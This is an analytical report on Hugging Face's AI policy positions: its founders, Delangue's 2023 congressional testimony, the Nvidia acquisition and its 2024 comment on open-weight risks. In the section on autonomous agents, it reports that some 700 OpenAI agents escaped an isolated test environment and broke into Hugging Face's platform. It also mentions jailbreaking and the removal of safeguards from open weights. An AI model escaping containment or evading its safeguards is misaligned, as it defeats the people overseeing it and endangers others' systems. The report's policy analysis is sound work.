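# Hugging Face's positions on AI policy and Julien Chaumond's place in them

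## Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face and the people who write its policy

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the most widely used platform for sharing artificial intelligence models and datasets. Three Frenchmen founded the company in New York in 2016: Clément Delangue (chief executive), Julien Chaumond (chief technology officer) and Thomas Wolf (chief science officer). The Hub holds more than two million models and has 18 million users, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse*. Anyone can publish a model there, download someone else's or try one out in a browser. Nvidia, the American chip maker, agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $13 billion, as Olivier reported in *Nvidia met la main sur Hugging Face* (2026).

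Since 2022 Hugging Face has also responded to many official consultations in Washington, Brussels and London, and it argues for open models in much of what it has filed. It files most of these documents under its own name, so working out whose arguments they are takes some care.

### The basic terms

A modern AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download the file.

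Open-source AI, a stricter idea borrowed from software, requires release terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the system. People disagree about what developers must release besides the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, decided in October 2024 that developers must also release the code and detailed information about the training data. Some critics wanted them to release the data itself. Many models that their makers advertise as open source meet neither standard and are only open-weight.

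With API access, the weights stay on the owner's servers, and customers send requests and get answers back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their leading models this way. The owner can refuse a request, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can do any of that once a person has downloaded the weights to their own computer, and most of the argument over open models starts from this difference.

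Gating is a setting on the Hub that falls between the two. A developer who switches it on makes users log in, share their username and email address and accept any terms before they can download. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Many models on the Hub also come with a model card, a standard document stating what the model is for, how its developer made it and where it fails.

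Lawmakers have added the term "compute threshold", which is the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations) in a model's training above which legal duties apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

### How a chatbot company came to run the Hub

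Delangue and Chaumond met in 2011. According to *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, Eifling's profile for the investor Sequoia Capital, the two took an online Stanford engineering course together in 2016 and gathered a study group of about three dozen people. The group included Wolf, a scientist turned patent lawyer who played in a band with Chaumond. By the end of the course, Delangue and Chaumond had asked him to join them. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers.

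A side project changed Hugging Face's direction. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that was strong for its time but ran only on TensorFlow, Google's programming framework. Within a week Hugging Face had a version working in PyTorch, a rival framework, and gave the code away. Researchers adopted it eagerly, and the company dropped the chatbot to build tools that help people share and run models. The Hub offered some 200,000 models when Eifling wrote in 2023, about a tenth of what it holds now.

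TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face makes its money from data storage, management tools and renting out computing power to run models. More open models therefore mean more business. This commercial interest is a reason to check the evidence for the company's arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong. The same applies to the closed laboratories that argue the other way.

The founders seem to agree on the general value of openness. Wolf told the news agency AFP in 2024 that decentralising AI was better for society. An employee interviewed in the Reuters Institute's *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI* said that all three founders, Chaumond included, had wanted a wide spread of investors so that none could control the company alone. The sale to Nvidia ends that arrangement.

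### What Chaumond has said and done

Chaumond studied at the École Polytechnique, France's elite engineering school, and took a computer science degree at Stanford. According to Eifling, he was working at the French economy ministry when he and Delangue joined forces. A CV on the profile site Stackforce shows no name but matches his career. It lists him as co-founder of a company called Glose in 2013, engineer at Stupeflix in 2015, and adviser to the deputy minister for digital affairs from January to July 2016. The deputy minister, Axelle Lemaire, was then taking the Digital Republic bill through parliament, which opened a good deal of government data and source code to the public. Neither Eifling nor the CV records what Chaumond advised on, and he was there for only about six months, so there is little basis for tracing his interest in openness to that law.

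Chaumond himself has written little about AI policy. Apart from short social media posts, his published writing is about products. In early 2025, his profile on the Hugging Face Hub, *Julien Chaumond*, listed his interests as "ML/AI for everyone" and building products that help communities. The articles under his name begin with a tutorial from early 2020 on training a language model from scratch. Later ones announce a choice of storage regions (2023), a security partnership with Wiz and the purchase of the storage company XetHub (both 2024), and a series of deals with firms that run models for customers (early 2025).

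One of them touches on regulation. In May 2023 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, chose Hugging Face as one of three companies, out of more than 40 candidates, for a programme that helps firms comply with personal data law. The announcement, Hugging Face (2023), calls compliance "a daunting and necessary endeavor" and welcomes the regulator's help. The post is friendly to regulation, but it uses "we" throughout and reads as a company statement, so it reveals little about Chaumond's own opinions.

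The only evidence of Chaumond's views on closed models and foreign competitors is one choice he made. In late 2024 he announced that HuggingChat, the company's public chatbot, would by default use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Around the same time Delangue, his co-founder and the company's chief executive, said on a podcast that he was a little worried about how many of the best open models now came from China. The two positions are compatible, since a chief technology officer may simply pick the best model he can download, but they suggest caution in assuming that Chaumond shares Delangue's views.

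Chaumond helped build the platform that Hugging Face's policy arguments rely on, and he probably shares his co-founders' preference for open models. His views on compute thresholds, liability and exemptions for open-source developers are not on record.

### Who writes the filings

Hugging Face describes its policy work as a "multidisciplinary and cross-organizational workstream" that sits outside any communications or global affairs department. Ethics researchers, members of the legal team and engineers contribute, including people who work on healthcare, art and evaluation. Most of the work consists of written answers to government requests for comment. Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society @ 🤗* lists such answers among the ongoing projects of the Machine Learning and Society research team. The company has not explained who approves the final texts or how much the founders change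 them.

Hugging Face's public list of policy materials has 36 entries from June 2022 to March 2026. Four name a person: two statements to Congress by Delangue, one by Margaret Mitchell, and oral evidence to the House of Lords by Irene Solaiman. None names Chaumond. In 2023 the American filings dealt with accountability, copyright and the government's own use of AI. Of the four made between December 2025 and March 2026, three were about scientific research and its workforce, and one was about the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

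Solaiman has led the policy work since 2022. Before that, she led public policy at OpenAI and started and led its research on bias and social impact, according to Aspen Digital's *Irene Solaiman*. In a 2021 study there, she showed that fine-tuning GPT-3 on fewer than a hundred carefully written texts could noticeably change how it handled sensitive subjects. She has been chief policy officer since 2025, according to *Irene Solaiman*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry.

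Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist, founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to MIT Technology Review's *Margaret Mitchell*. She studies language technology and how its errors affect some groups of people more than others. Yacine Jernite heads the Machine Learning and Society team. He wrote his doctorate at New York University on language modelling and medical applications, then spent two years at Meta's AI laboratory. He coordinated the data work in BigScience, according to Tech Policy Press' *Yacine Jernite*.

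BigScience, which Hugging Face hosted, brought together hundreds of researchers to train a large language model in public. In 2022 it produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that works in 46 human languages. The participants had to decide whose text to collect, how to protect personal information and which uses the licence should forbid. Several of the company's later filings deal with the same problems, which its staff could write about from experience. Jernite's team grew out of the project. He marked the team's third anniversary in October 2025 in a post written with the philosopher Giada Pistilli, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Sasha Luccioni, who led work on rating the energy use of AI systems.

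The core of the group was still there in 2026. In March, Solaiman published a survey of open-source AI for the company. In May, Hugging Face's company page still listed Jernite, Delangue and Chaumond as members, and Mitchell's profile still belonged to company groups. These memberships are only rough evidence of employment.

### From research to policy: model cards

Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues (2019) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, while Mitchell was at Google. They wanted every released model to come with a short document giving its intended uses, the data behind it and its test results broken down by group. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its overall error rate looked acceptable, but the breakdown by age and sex showed that it was far more often wrong when it labelled an older man as smiling.

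The harm a model does depends heavily on where people use it, and its developer cannot foresee every use, so those who deploy it need to know what the developer tested and what failed. Even a university group or a volunteer project can put this in a model card with little effort. A government can therefore ask for disclosure without deciding who may release a model. Open developers can comply as easily as closed ones, perhaps more easily, since outsiders can check an open model against its card.

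The weak point of model cards is that developers often don't fill them in properly. Liang, Rajani, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the cards on the Hub in *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI*. The sections on training were usually complete, but developers most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. A cautious user would want to read the first two of these. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that developers have some incentive to document their work, but so far it has not been enough.

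### From research to policy: the gradient of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Solaiman argued that developers have at least six ways to release a system and that the usual choice between open and closed leaves out most of them.

| Level of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a published description | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
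| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from the user's own software | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights | OPT (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Solaiman had worked on the staged release of GPT-2, which OpenAI put out in four sizes over nine months in 2019, watching for misuse before each step. Each level further down the table gives outsiders more power to inspect and adapt the system, and leaves the developer with less control over what happens to it. Closed systems have dangers too, because they let a few companies decide what everyone else may learn about the technology. Solaiman thought the choice of level should depend on the system, and that every level needs safeguards.

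A law that regulates "open models" as one class would treat a gated research model and an unrestricted download alike, and would miss a hosted system that anyone can abuse through a website. Legislators could instead base a developer's duties on what it releases and to whom. In March 2023, a month after the paper, Hugging Face published a newsletter on what it calls ethical openness, which combines open release with documentation, access controls and moderation. Hugging Face's Irene Solaiman lists it among her articles.

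The step from API access to downloadable weights is an awkward feature of the gradient for a company that favours openness, because it cannot be reversed. A developer who starts with closed access can still release the weights later. A smooth scale makes the two options look close together, but critics of open release would say that this one step matters more than all the others combined.

### The platform as evidence

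When Hugging Face writes to governments about AI, it routinely points to its own working systems as examples of what it recommends, which few other organisations can do. In an earlier version of its policy page, from 2024, Hugging Face says that it invests in "transparency mechanisms" and "platform safeguards", and links the two phrases to its material on model cards and to the Hub's content guidelines. It also promises to "translate our lessons to policy".

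The argument is roughly that openness and control can go together, and that the law should encourage the combination. Developers on the Hub publish openly and still attach documentation, restrict who may download and report abusive material, so on this view opponents are wrong to claim that open release means no control at all.

There is good evidence that Hugging Face's safeguards are practical, but weaker evidence that they reduce harm. Thousands of developers use gating, which gives them a record of who asked for a model. But it governs only the first download. After Meta put Llama 2 on the Hub behind a gate, other users uploaded ungated copies to the same site. Model cards depend on the developer's goodwill, since the Hub lets people publish models without one. Moderation also has gaps. For example, a July 2026 letter to the company, published by Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026),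 cited tests in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the Hub readily undressed a photograph of a woman. A platform can show that a safeguard is practical by running it, but to show that it reduces harm, it would need figures such as how many refused applicants obtained the model elsewhere, which are much harder to get.

### Is the company accelerationist?

In early 2025, Chaumond's Hub profile listed him as a member of a group called "open/ acc". The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022 and holds that society should advance technology, above all AI, as fast as it can. Delangue has sometimes sounded close to this view. He told Eifling in 2023 that AI was a new way to build technology and "not Skynet", and he thought worries about a future superhuman AI were misplaced.

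Hugging Face's own ethicists oppose developing fully autonomous AI agents, a position accelerationists would reject. In February 2025 Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, all at the company, published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which ranks AI systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks which tools to use, and decides whether to carry on with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code outside any limits that people have set.

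The paper then considers how each level of autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, mainly speed and convenience. The risks grow too, because each level removes a point at which a person could notice a mistake, and errors early in a chain of actions feed into later ones. As a historical warning, the paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported some 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People compared the report with other warning systems and stood the forces down. The paper concludes that developers should keep to agents over which a person retains some control, and should not build the top level.

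It is unclear how far this binds the company. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face released smolagents, a free library for building agents that act by writing and running code. Users can confine that code to a sealed environment, which keeps such an agent below the paper's top level, but not far below it, and only if the user chooses that setting. The paper's proposal is most open to criticism here, because "fully autonomous" describes how someone runs a system as much as how someone built it. A rule against developing such agents would therefore be hard to write and harder to enforce, particularly for software that anyone may download and change.

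Events have given more support to its diagnosis. TechCentral.ie reports that in July 2026 some 700 autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own platform. That is very nearly the failure the authors had in mind. The agents came from a closed laboratory, so supporters and opponents of open weights can both cite the episode.

"Accelerationist" is a poor label for Hugging Face as a whole, and Chaumond's membership of a Hub group is only weak evidence that it fits even him. Open release does speed up development in one sense, because each published model saves the next developer from starting from nothing, and the company has never treated this as a drawback. But its staff argue mostly about who gets to use, inspect and change AI, and some of them want one kind of AI never to be built.

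## The case for openness in Delangue's 2023 testimony to Congress

On 22 June 2023 Delangue testified before the US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired it, wanted to know how Congress could support AI innovation in the national interest. He worried about China, and cited a ranking in which nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese. Delangue therefore had to explain why giving AI models away would help the United States.

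The official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists four other witnesses. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Shahin Farshchi was a partner at the venture capital firm Lux Capital. Rumman Chowdhury, a fellow at Harvard, had worked on the accountability of Twitter's algorithms, and Dewey Murdick headed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lucas mentioned that Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, and Farshchi named the company as one of Lux's investments. Because of this investment, Delangue's and Farshchi's support for open-source AI shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

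Delangue's written statement, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), draws on his staff's research and is more careful than his five-minute speech. The speech focused on history and economic opportunity and left out the dangers of open release. Two of his best-known ideas, that law should regulate the uses of AI and that Hugging Face resembles a library, came up only when members of Congress questioned him.

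### From open research to the national interest

Delangue began his argument by telling the committee that open science and open source had driven most of the progress in AI. His main example was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. He also cited free software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which researchers use to build and train models.

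The history is sound, but it supports publishing research and tools more strongly than publishing the weights of every finished model. OpenAI built a closed product from open research. Delangue worried that if everyone did this, the next generation would have less to build on, and some evidence supported this concern. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI and Google had publicly declined to report how they built GPT-4 and PaLM 2, then their newest models.

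Delangue also argued that openness helps with safety, because outsiders with access to a model and its training data can audit it, find its faults and test repairs. He gave the example of watermarking, which nudges a model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-made. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed a popular method using OPT, an open model from Meta. The example supports open research but complicates the case for open release, because this watermark is added as the software picks each word, and anyone running the weights on their own computer can leave it out.

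Outsiders can sometimes examine a model that isn't available for public download. Chowdhury told the House committee that Twitter had once invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping program. People found faults her team had missed, such as a tendency to crop out soldiers in camouflage. She wanted independent researchers to have access to models and legal protection when they test them. A company could grant both while keeping its weights private, which weakens the claim that safety research depends on open weights. But researchers would then need the company's permission, which they don't need to study a public model.

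Delangue's third premise is economic. He said that 15,000 small companies and other organisations were building with AI through Hugging Face, including marble cutters using AI to identify materials and print shops using it to design T-shirts. He expected most businesses to want small, specialised models, because a bank's chatbot, for example, doesn't need to explain the meaning of life. Open models let these businesses adapt what others have made, and give universities and charities some power to counterbalance the largest companies.

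This works for adapting models, but free weights don't lower the cost of training a leading one or change the terms on which start-ups raise money. Farshchi put the cost at more than $100 million and complained that Google and Microsoft were requiring start-ups they invested in to spend the money on the investor's computers.

Delangue concluded from this that openness serves the national interest. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who generally supports open source, asked how America could lead if its competitors copied everything. Delangue replied that America led because of openness and that its lead was shrinking as the field became less open. He offered no evidence that openness had caused the lead, and Lieu had another explanation, that inventors come to the United States because its courts protect their property. In late 2024, Delangue worried about how many of the best open models came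 from China, which is consistent with either view. It could be a reason for American companies to release more, or a sign that openness doesn't favour any particular country.

### Ethical openness and the requests to Congress

Delangue did not defend publishing everything without conditions. He defended ethical openness, and sorted its safeguards into three kinds:

- **Institutional policies**, chiefly documentation such as model cards.
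- **Technical safeguards.** His written example was gating, and in his speech he mentioned staged releases.
- **Community safeguards**, such as moderation by users. In the speech he added datasets that people can opt into or out of.

In his written testimony, Delangue admitted that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", but warned that fully closed systems can hide illegal or harmful data from researchers and democratic institutions. The risk of misuse was topical, and VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned* reported the hearing alongside a recent letter about the misuse of LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked.

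Delangue's safeguards don't fully solve the problem he admitted. A model card informs honest users but doesn't prevent misuse, and moderators can remove a file from the Hub but not the copies people have already downloaded. Gating is easy to get round, as the copies of Llama 2 showed, and staged release only delays full access. Delangue also recommended licences that forbid certain uses, but these will deter companies with legal departments much more than criminals. How much these gaps matter depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people can already do. Marginal risk became the centre of Hugging Face's argument in 2024.

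His requests to Congress were modest. He wanted thorough documentation of models, datasets and how projects are run, because writing down a risk may discourage a developer from going further and leaves a record for reviewers. He wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency behind a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, to measure harms better and adapt the framework to particular systems such as language models. He also supported the National AI Research Resource, a planned public pool of computing power and data that would help researchers outside the big companies.

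None of this would have forced a company to open its models or stopped one from doing so. Delangue discussed documentation under a heading that includes the word "mandates", but he proposed no legal duty or penalty. That omission matters because voluntary model cards are patchy.

### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Lucas put the main regulatory question to Matheny first, asking whether the law should restrict whole categories of AI or each agency should regulate uses in its own field, as the Department of Transportation can for self-driving cars. Matheny answered that for the most worrying models, the large general ones, "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases". He preferred to test those models.

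Lucas then asked Delangue how Congress could avoid stifling innovation. Delangue said rules should focus on the fields and uses with greater risks. He compared AI to software, saying that the law regulates how people use software in particular fields rather than software in general.

There are good reasons for this approach. The same language model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for a regulator. An employer knows how it uses the model, while a student who published it two years earlier does not. Agencies that already supervise banks or hospitals also understand what can go wrong there. The approach suits Hugging Face because it spares open developers most of the burden, but these reasons don't depend on the company's interests.

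A rule about uses can be enforced only against users an agency can find. An agency can find a bank and revoke its licence, but someone who downloads a model to write malicious code is already breaking the law and will not comply with the rule. Matheny told the House committee that people might misuse the largest models to develop cyber or biological weapons or to spread disinformation on a huge scale. He therefore wanted developers to carry out red teaming, in which experts try to make a model do harm, before publishing such a model, since they cannot take it back afterwards.

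He also wanted companies to report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, and suggested 10^26 operations as a threshold. To enforce testing, he proposed that any cloud provider wanting federal contracts should have to require safety tests from every company training large models on its machines, including companies with no federal contract of their own. Chowdhury thought a licence might make sense for a product above a certain scale of impact, but did not want to stop students from experimenting for fun.

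Delangue's only reply to the case for testing was that secrecy slows the United States more than it slows China. That may be true, but a developer can test a model before release without keeping it secret afterwards. In his written statement, Delangue came closer to Matheny's position by asking for better risk evaluations of all AI systems, however open they are.

The two approaches can work together. Rules on uses can address everyday harms, and tests before release can cover a small number of very large models. Neither man told the hearing what should happen when a model fails its test. That question is harder for open developers because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

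### The library analogy

Darrell Issa, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for copyright, asked whether AI companies could treat training on other people's books as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Delangue said some people described Hugging Face as a giant library. He argued that society accepts libraries lending books because this contributes to public progress, and that it should accept the use of protected works for open science and open source for the same reason. He said private commercial use "should be approached differently".

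The comparison with a library is weak because a library buys a book and lends it to one reader at a time, whereas a developer copies the whole text and may end up with a model that competes with the author for work. The law also cannot easily separate open from commercial use, because open-source terms let anyone build a business on the resulting model, as Delangue had just praised thousands of companies for doing. Under his rule, one group could train a model openly without paying authors, and another could sell services based on it.

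Delangue was more convincing when he added that nobody can tell which copyrighted works went into a closed system. Bommasani and colleagues found that few developers revealed anything about the copyright status of their training data. An author can't ask for payment without knowing that a company used the work. But the remedy is to disclose the data, and a developer can release a model's weights without doing that.

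### The Stanford score

Delangue's most specific evidence that openness helps with regulation was the same Stanford study, published a week before the hearing. He wrote that BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, was the only provider to score "above 75%" on compliance with the EU's AI Act. In his speech, he said Stanford had assessed BLOOM as the most compliant model.

Bommasani and colleagues had written "at least 75%", and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) gave the score as 36 out of 48, which is exactly 75%. The slip is trivial, and what the score measured matters more.

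The law was still a draft, which the European Parliament had adopted the day before the study came out. The researchers found 22 requirements in it for developers of large general models. They selected the 12 they could judge from public information and graded ten developers on each, from 0 to 4. Two of them scored the developers separately, and the whole team then settled the final marks.

Five of the 12 requirements concerned data and computing resources, where open projects did very well. EleutherAI, a group that publishes its models openly, earned 19 points out of 20. Only three concerned deployment, or how a developer puts a model into use, where closed developers had the advantage. Google's PaLM 2 earned 11 points out of 12 in that category. The overall ranking therefore depended partly on which requirements the researchers were able to grade, and they warned that they had left out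 some of the most substantive ones. Delangue did not mention that the researchers had thanked Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, among several people who gave feedback, though this is normal academic practice and not evidence of bias.

BigScience did rank first, and Delangue's written claim that open systems "can be more compliant" is fair. The study shows that open developers disclosed more about how they had built their models. It provides no evidence that open models are safer in use, and on control of deployment its evidence favors closed developers. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's marks on every requirement would have scored 42, so each could have learned from the other.

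### From the Senate to the AI Action Plan

That autumn the Senate held a series of private meetings called AI Insight Forums. Hugging Face lists two statements it prepared for them, one by Delangue for the opening session in September 2023 and one by Mitchell in November. According to CDIA's *Topics and Issues*, Delangue attended the opening session with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, told reporters afterwards that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). This put Delangue on record as favouring some regulation, along with the heads of the closed laboratories, who had quite different rules in mind.

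In March 2025, while the Trump administration was drafting an AI Action Plan, Hugging Face again argued that openness fits American interests. The Digital Insider's *Hugging Face calls for open-source focus in the AI Action Plan* describes a response with three pillars, the first of which was strengthening open-source AI. The company argued that technical progress comes from many kinds of institutions and asked the government to support the infrastructure they need. Delangue had told the House much the same two years earlier, and he too had appealed to American values. The argument changed little for the new administration, probably because it had always rested on competition and national leadership as much as on safety.

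Society Speaks' *Hugging Face's Clem Delangue on open source AI and the LLM bubble* (2026) summarises an interview in which Delangue said that the real bubble was in large language models sold through APIs. This extends his 2023 prediction that businesses would prefer small, specialised models, but it is in tension with his case for public support. If the closed laboratories are a bubble, the market will shrink them, and the government has less reason to help build a counterweight.

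### The sale to Nvidia

Delangue told the House that openness would help society "counterbalance the power of big private companies". Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face on 3 September 2026. Nvidia is the largest company in the world by market value, according to Hess (2026), *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* puts the price at about $12.93 billion, more than six times Hugging Face's valuation at the time of the hearing. Shareholders are to receive $11.9 billion and employees who stay up to $1 billion in shares, according to a Taiwanese report, 方 (2026), *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*.

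Nvidia presents the purchase as support for an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's. It has promised to keep Hugging Face open source. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also promised to let Hugging Face work with other chip and cloud companies. The open-source promise is easy to believe because Nvidia sells the chips that people run models on, so it gains when more people can download models.

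The second promise matters more, because Nvidia could leave every model free and still use the platform to favour itself. For instance, it could make Hugging Face's software run best on Nvidia chips, or steer users who rent computing power towards its partners. Those who doubt such promises can point to SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia bought the company in 2025, which worried AI specialists who relied on open access to the software, and Nvidia gave similar assurances. This comes from 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of reporting by Reuters.

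In late October 2026, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the Hugging Face deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The questions are part of a wider antitrust investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials also want to know whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and other processors (鲍). Farshchi made a similar complaint to Congress in 2023, accusing Google and Microsoft of using their control of computing power to tie start-ups to them. The investigation does not prove wrongdoing and may end without a lawsuit.

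The sale exposes a gap in the argument Delangue made to the House, which dealt with access to models but not with who should own the platform that distributes them. Open weights do limit the power of whoever owns the Hub, since users can keep the copies they have and publish them elsewhere. Customers of a closed laboratory would have less protection if someone bought it. But millions of people also rely on the Hub to find models, and one company can own it no matter how open its contents are.

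At the end of October the Justice Department had not publicly issued a "second request", the formal demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review, 方 reported. Nvidia still needs regulators' approval and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

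## How risky are open weights? The 2024 comment to the NTIA

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department, among other things, whether publishing the weights of powerful models is dangerous and what the government should do about it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, took on the task. It published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 21 February 2024 and gave the public five weeks to respond.

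The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are large general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. The NTIA thought open models might help small businesses, universities and outside auditors, but worried that nobody monitors how people use them. It asked roughly 40 questions, including whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fall short of safety standards.

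In its 20-page comment, Hugging Face argued that the risks of open-weight models are mostly similar to those of other software and depend on the context of use.

### What "open" and "widely available" mean

Hugging Face wanted the NTIA to consider three components when judging how open a model is: its datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. For example, outsiders who want to know why a model produces abusive images need to see its training data as well as its weights.

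The NTIA had suggested defining "widely available" by a number of recipients, such as 10,000 or a million. Hugging Face replied that who gets the model matters as well as how many people do. An independent body could use gating to give a varied group of researchers the weights without releasing them to the general public. A free chatbot can give far more people access to a closed model than could run the weights themselves.

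These distinctions are more useful for research policy than for the question Biden asked, because one malicious user with the right hardware may be enough to do harm. In its final report, the NTIA used a simpler definition, under which a model's weights are widely available if the public can download them.

### The risk test

The most valuable part of Hugging Face's answer is a short test for when models add to the danger of an attack. Any existing model, open or closed, makes matters worse under these conditions:

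- it introduces a new way to attack;
- it reduces the overall cost of an attack, by generating material or distributing it;
- the attackers cannot build a model tailored to their purpose.

Open weights can be riskier than an API when these additional conditions are met:

- the attack needs fine-tuning, or further training, that the API does not allow;
- software can easily identify the malicious content as malicious;
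- the safeguards withstand basic evasion, such as "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions.

Hugging Face did not say whether all the conditions must hold together, but the word "additional" suggests that they must. The reasoning is that an API is safer only if its owner can stop misuse. If the owner cannot tell a criminal's request from an innocent one, or if anyone can bypass the model's refusals, keeping the weights private does little to prevent misuse.

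That standard is fair, but it leaves out some of what an API owner can do. The owner keeps records, so it can trace and ban a customer after a crime even if no filter caught the request. It can also fix a weak safeguard later. A developer who publishes weights because today's API safeguards are poor gives up the chance to benefit from better ones.

### Intimate images and cloned voices

Hugging Face ranked non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual pictures or videos of people who didn't agree to them) as the most serious and pressing risk of new models. It based this ranking on how new the technology is, how easily abuse can spread, how severe the harm is and how much difference openness makes.

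Its own test supports that ranking. Image models let people fabricate realistic nude pictures of someone who has never shared one, which once took considerable skill and time. Most abusers could not train such a model from scratch, but they can fine-tune an open one on photographs of the victim. Software can also recognise nudity fairly well, so a closed service has a real chance of blocking these images. The case is weakest on whether such safeguards resist evasion, since the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that open models do increase the marginal risk here, because they let people produce such images quickly and in large numbers.

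Hugging Face replied that open training data helps people find the causes. This argument is partly persuasive. Researchers found child abuse images in the data used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular open image model, because the dataset was public. But by then people had already downloaded the model, and publishing the data did not require publishing the weights.

For voice cloning, Hugging Face thought the marginal risk of open weights was less certain, since hosted services can do as much harm "with little recourse". In January 2024 someone used a closed voice model to imitate President Biden in automated calls discouraging people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. A hosted service can copy a voice without special fine-tuning, and a cloned voice reading an ordinary sentence contains nothing malicious for a filter to detect. Open weights therefore add little marginal risk.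 But "little recourse" is an overstatement. The news article Hugging Face cited for it reported that the voice company ElevenLabs had banned the account blamed for the recording, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

### The case against a compute threshold

Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The NTIA asked whether such a threshold would remain useful. Hugging Face thought it would not, because no single measure reliably shows what a model can do, and developers will adapt to any threshold set in law. The models that worried Hugging Face most were also far too small to be covered. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, while the order's definition of a dual-use model began at tens of billions.

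Hugging Face proposed that developers first report voluntarily which repeatable evaluations they had run across a range of risks. Mandatory duties would then depend on how a model was used and deployed, much as Delangue had told Congress. All commercial products would face strong transparency requirements. Models that need a lot of cloud computing because of their size or number of users would get extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits.

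A compute threshold is crude, but a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used before it releases a model. Nobody knows how many users a model will have until after release, when an open developer can no longer withdraw it. Scrutiny by scale of deployment therefore suits closed services much better than open weights, and it would put most of the burden on Hugging Face's closed competitors. A regulator could instead use compute only to decide which models to test, and base any further requirements on the results. Hugging Face objected that evaluations were not mature enough for that either. This view was reasonable in 2024, but it left the government with no firm check before release.

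### Weights that nobody can take back

The strongest objections to open release concern the loss of control over a model. Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and some developers never use a platform. The French company Mistral, for instance, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also remove a model's safeguards for much less than the cost of training a new model. The NTIA accepted both points and added that the methods closed providers use against jailbreaking do not work reliably on open weights.

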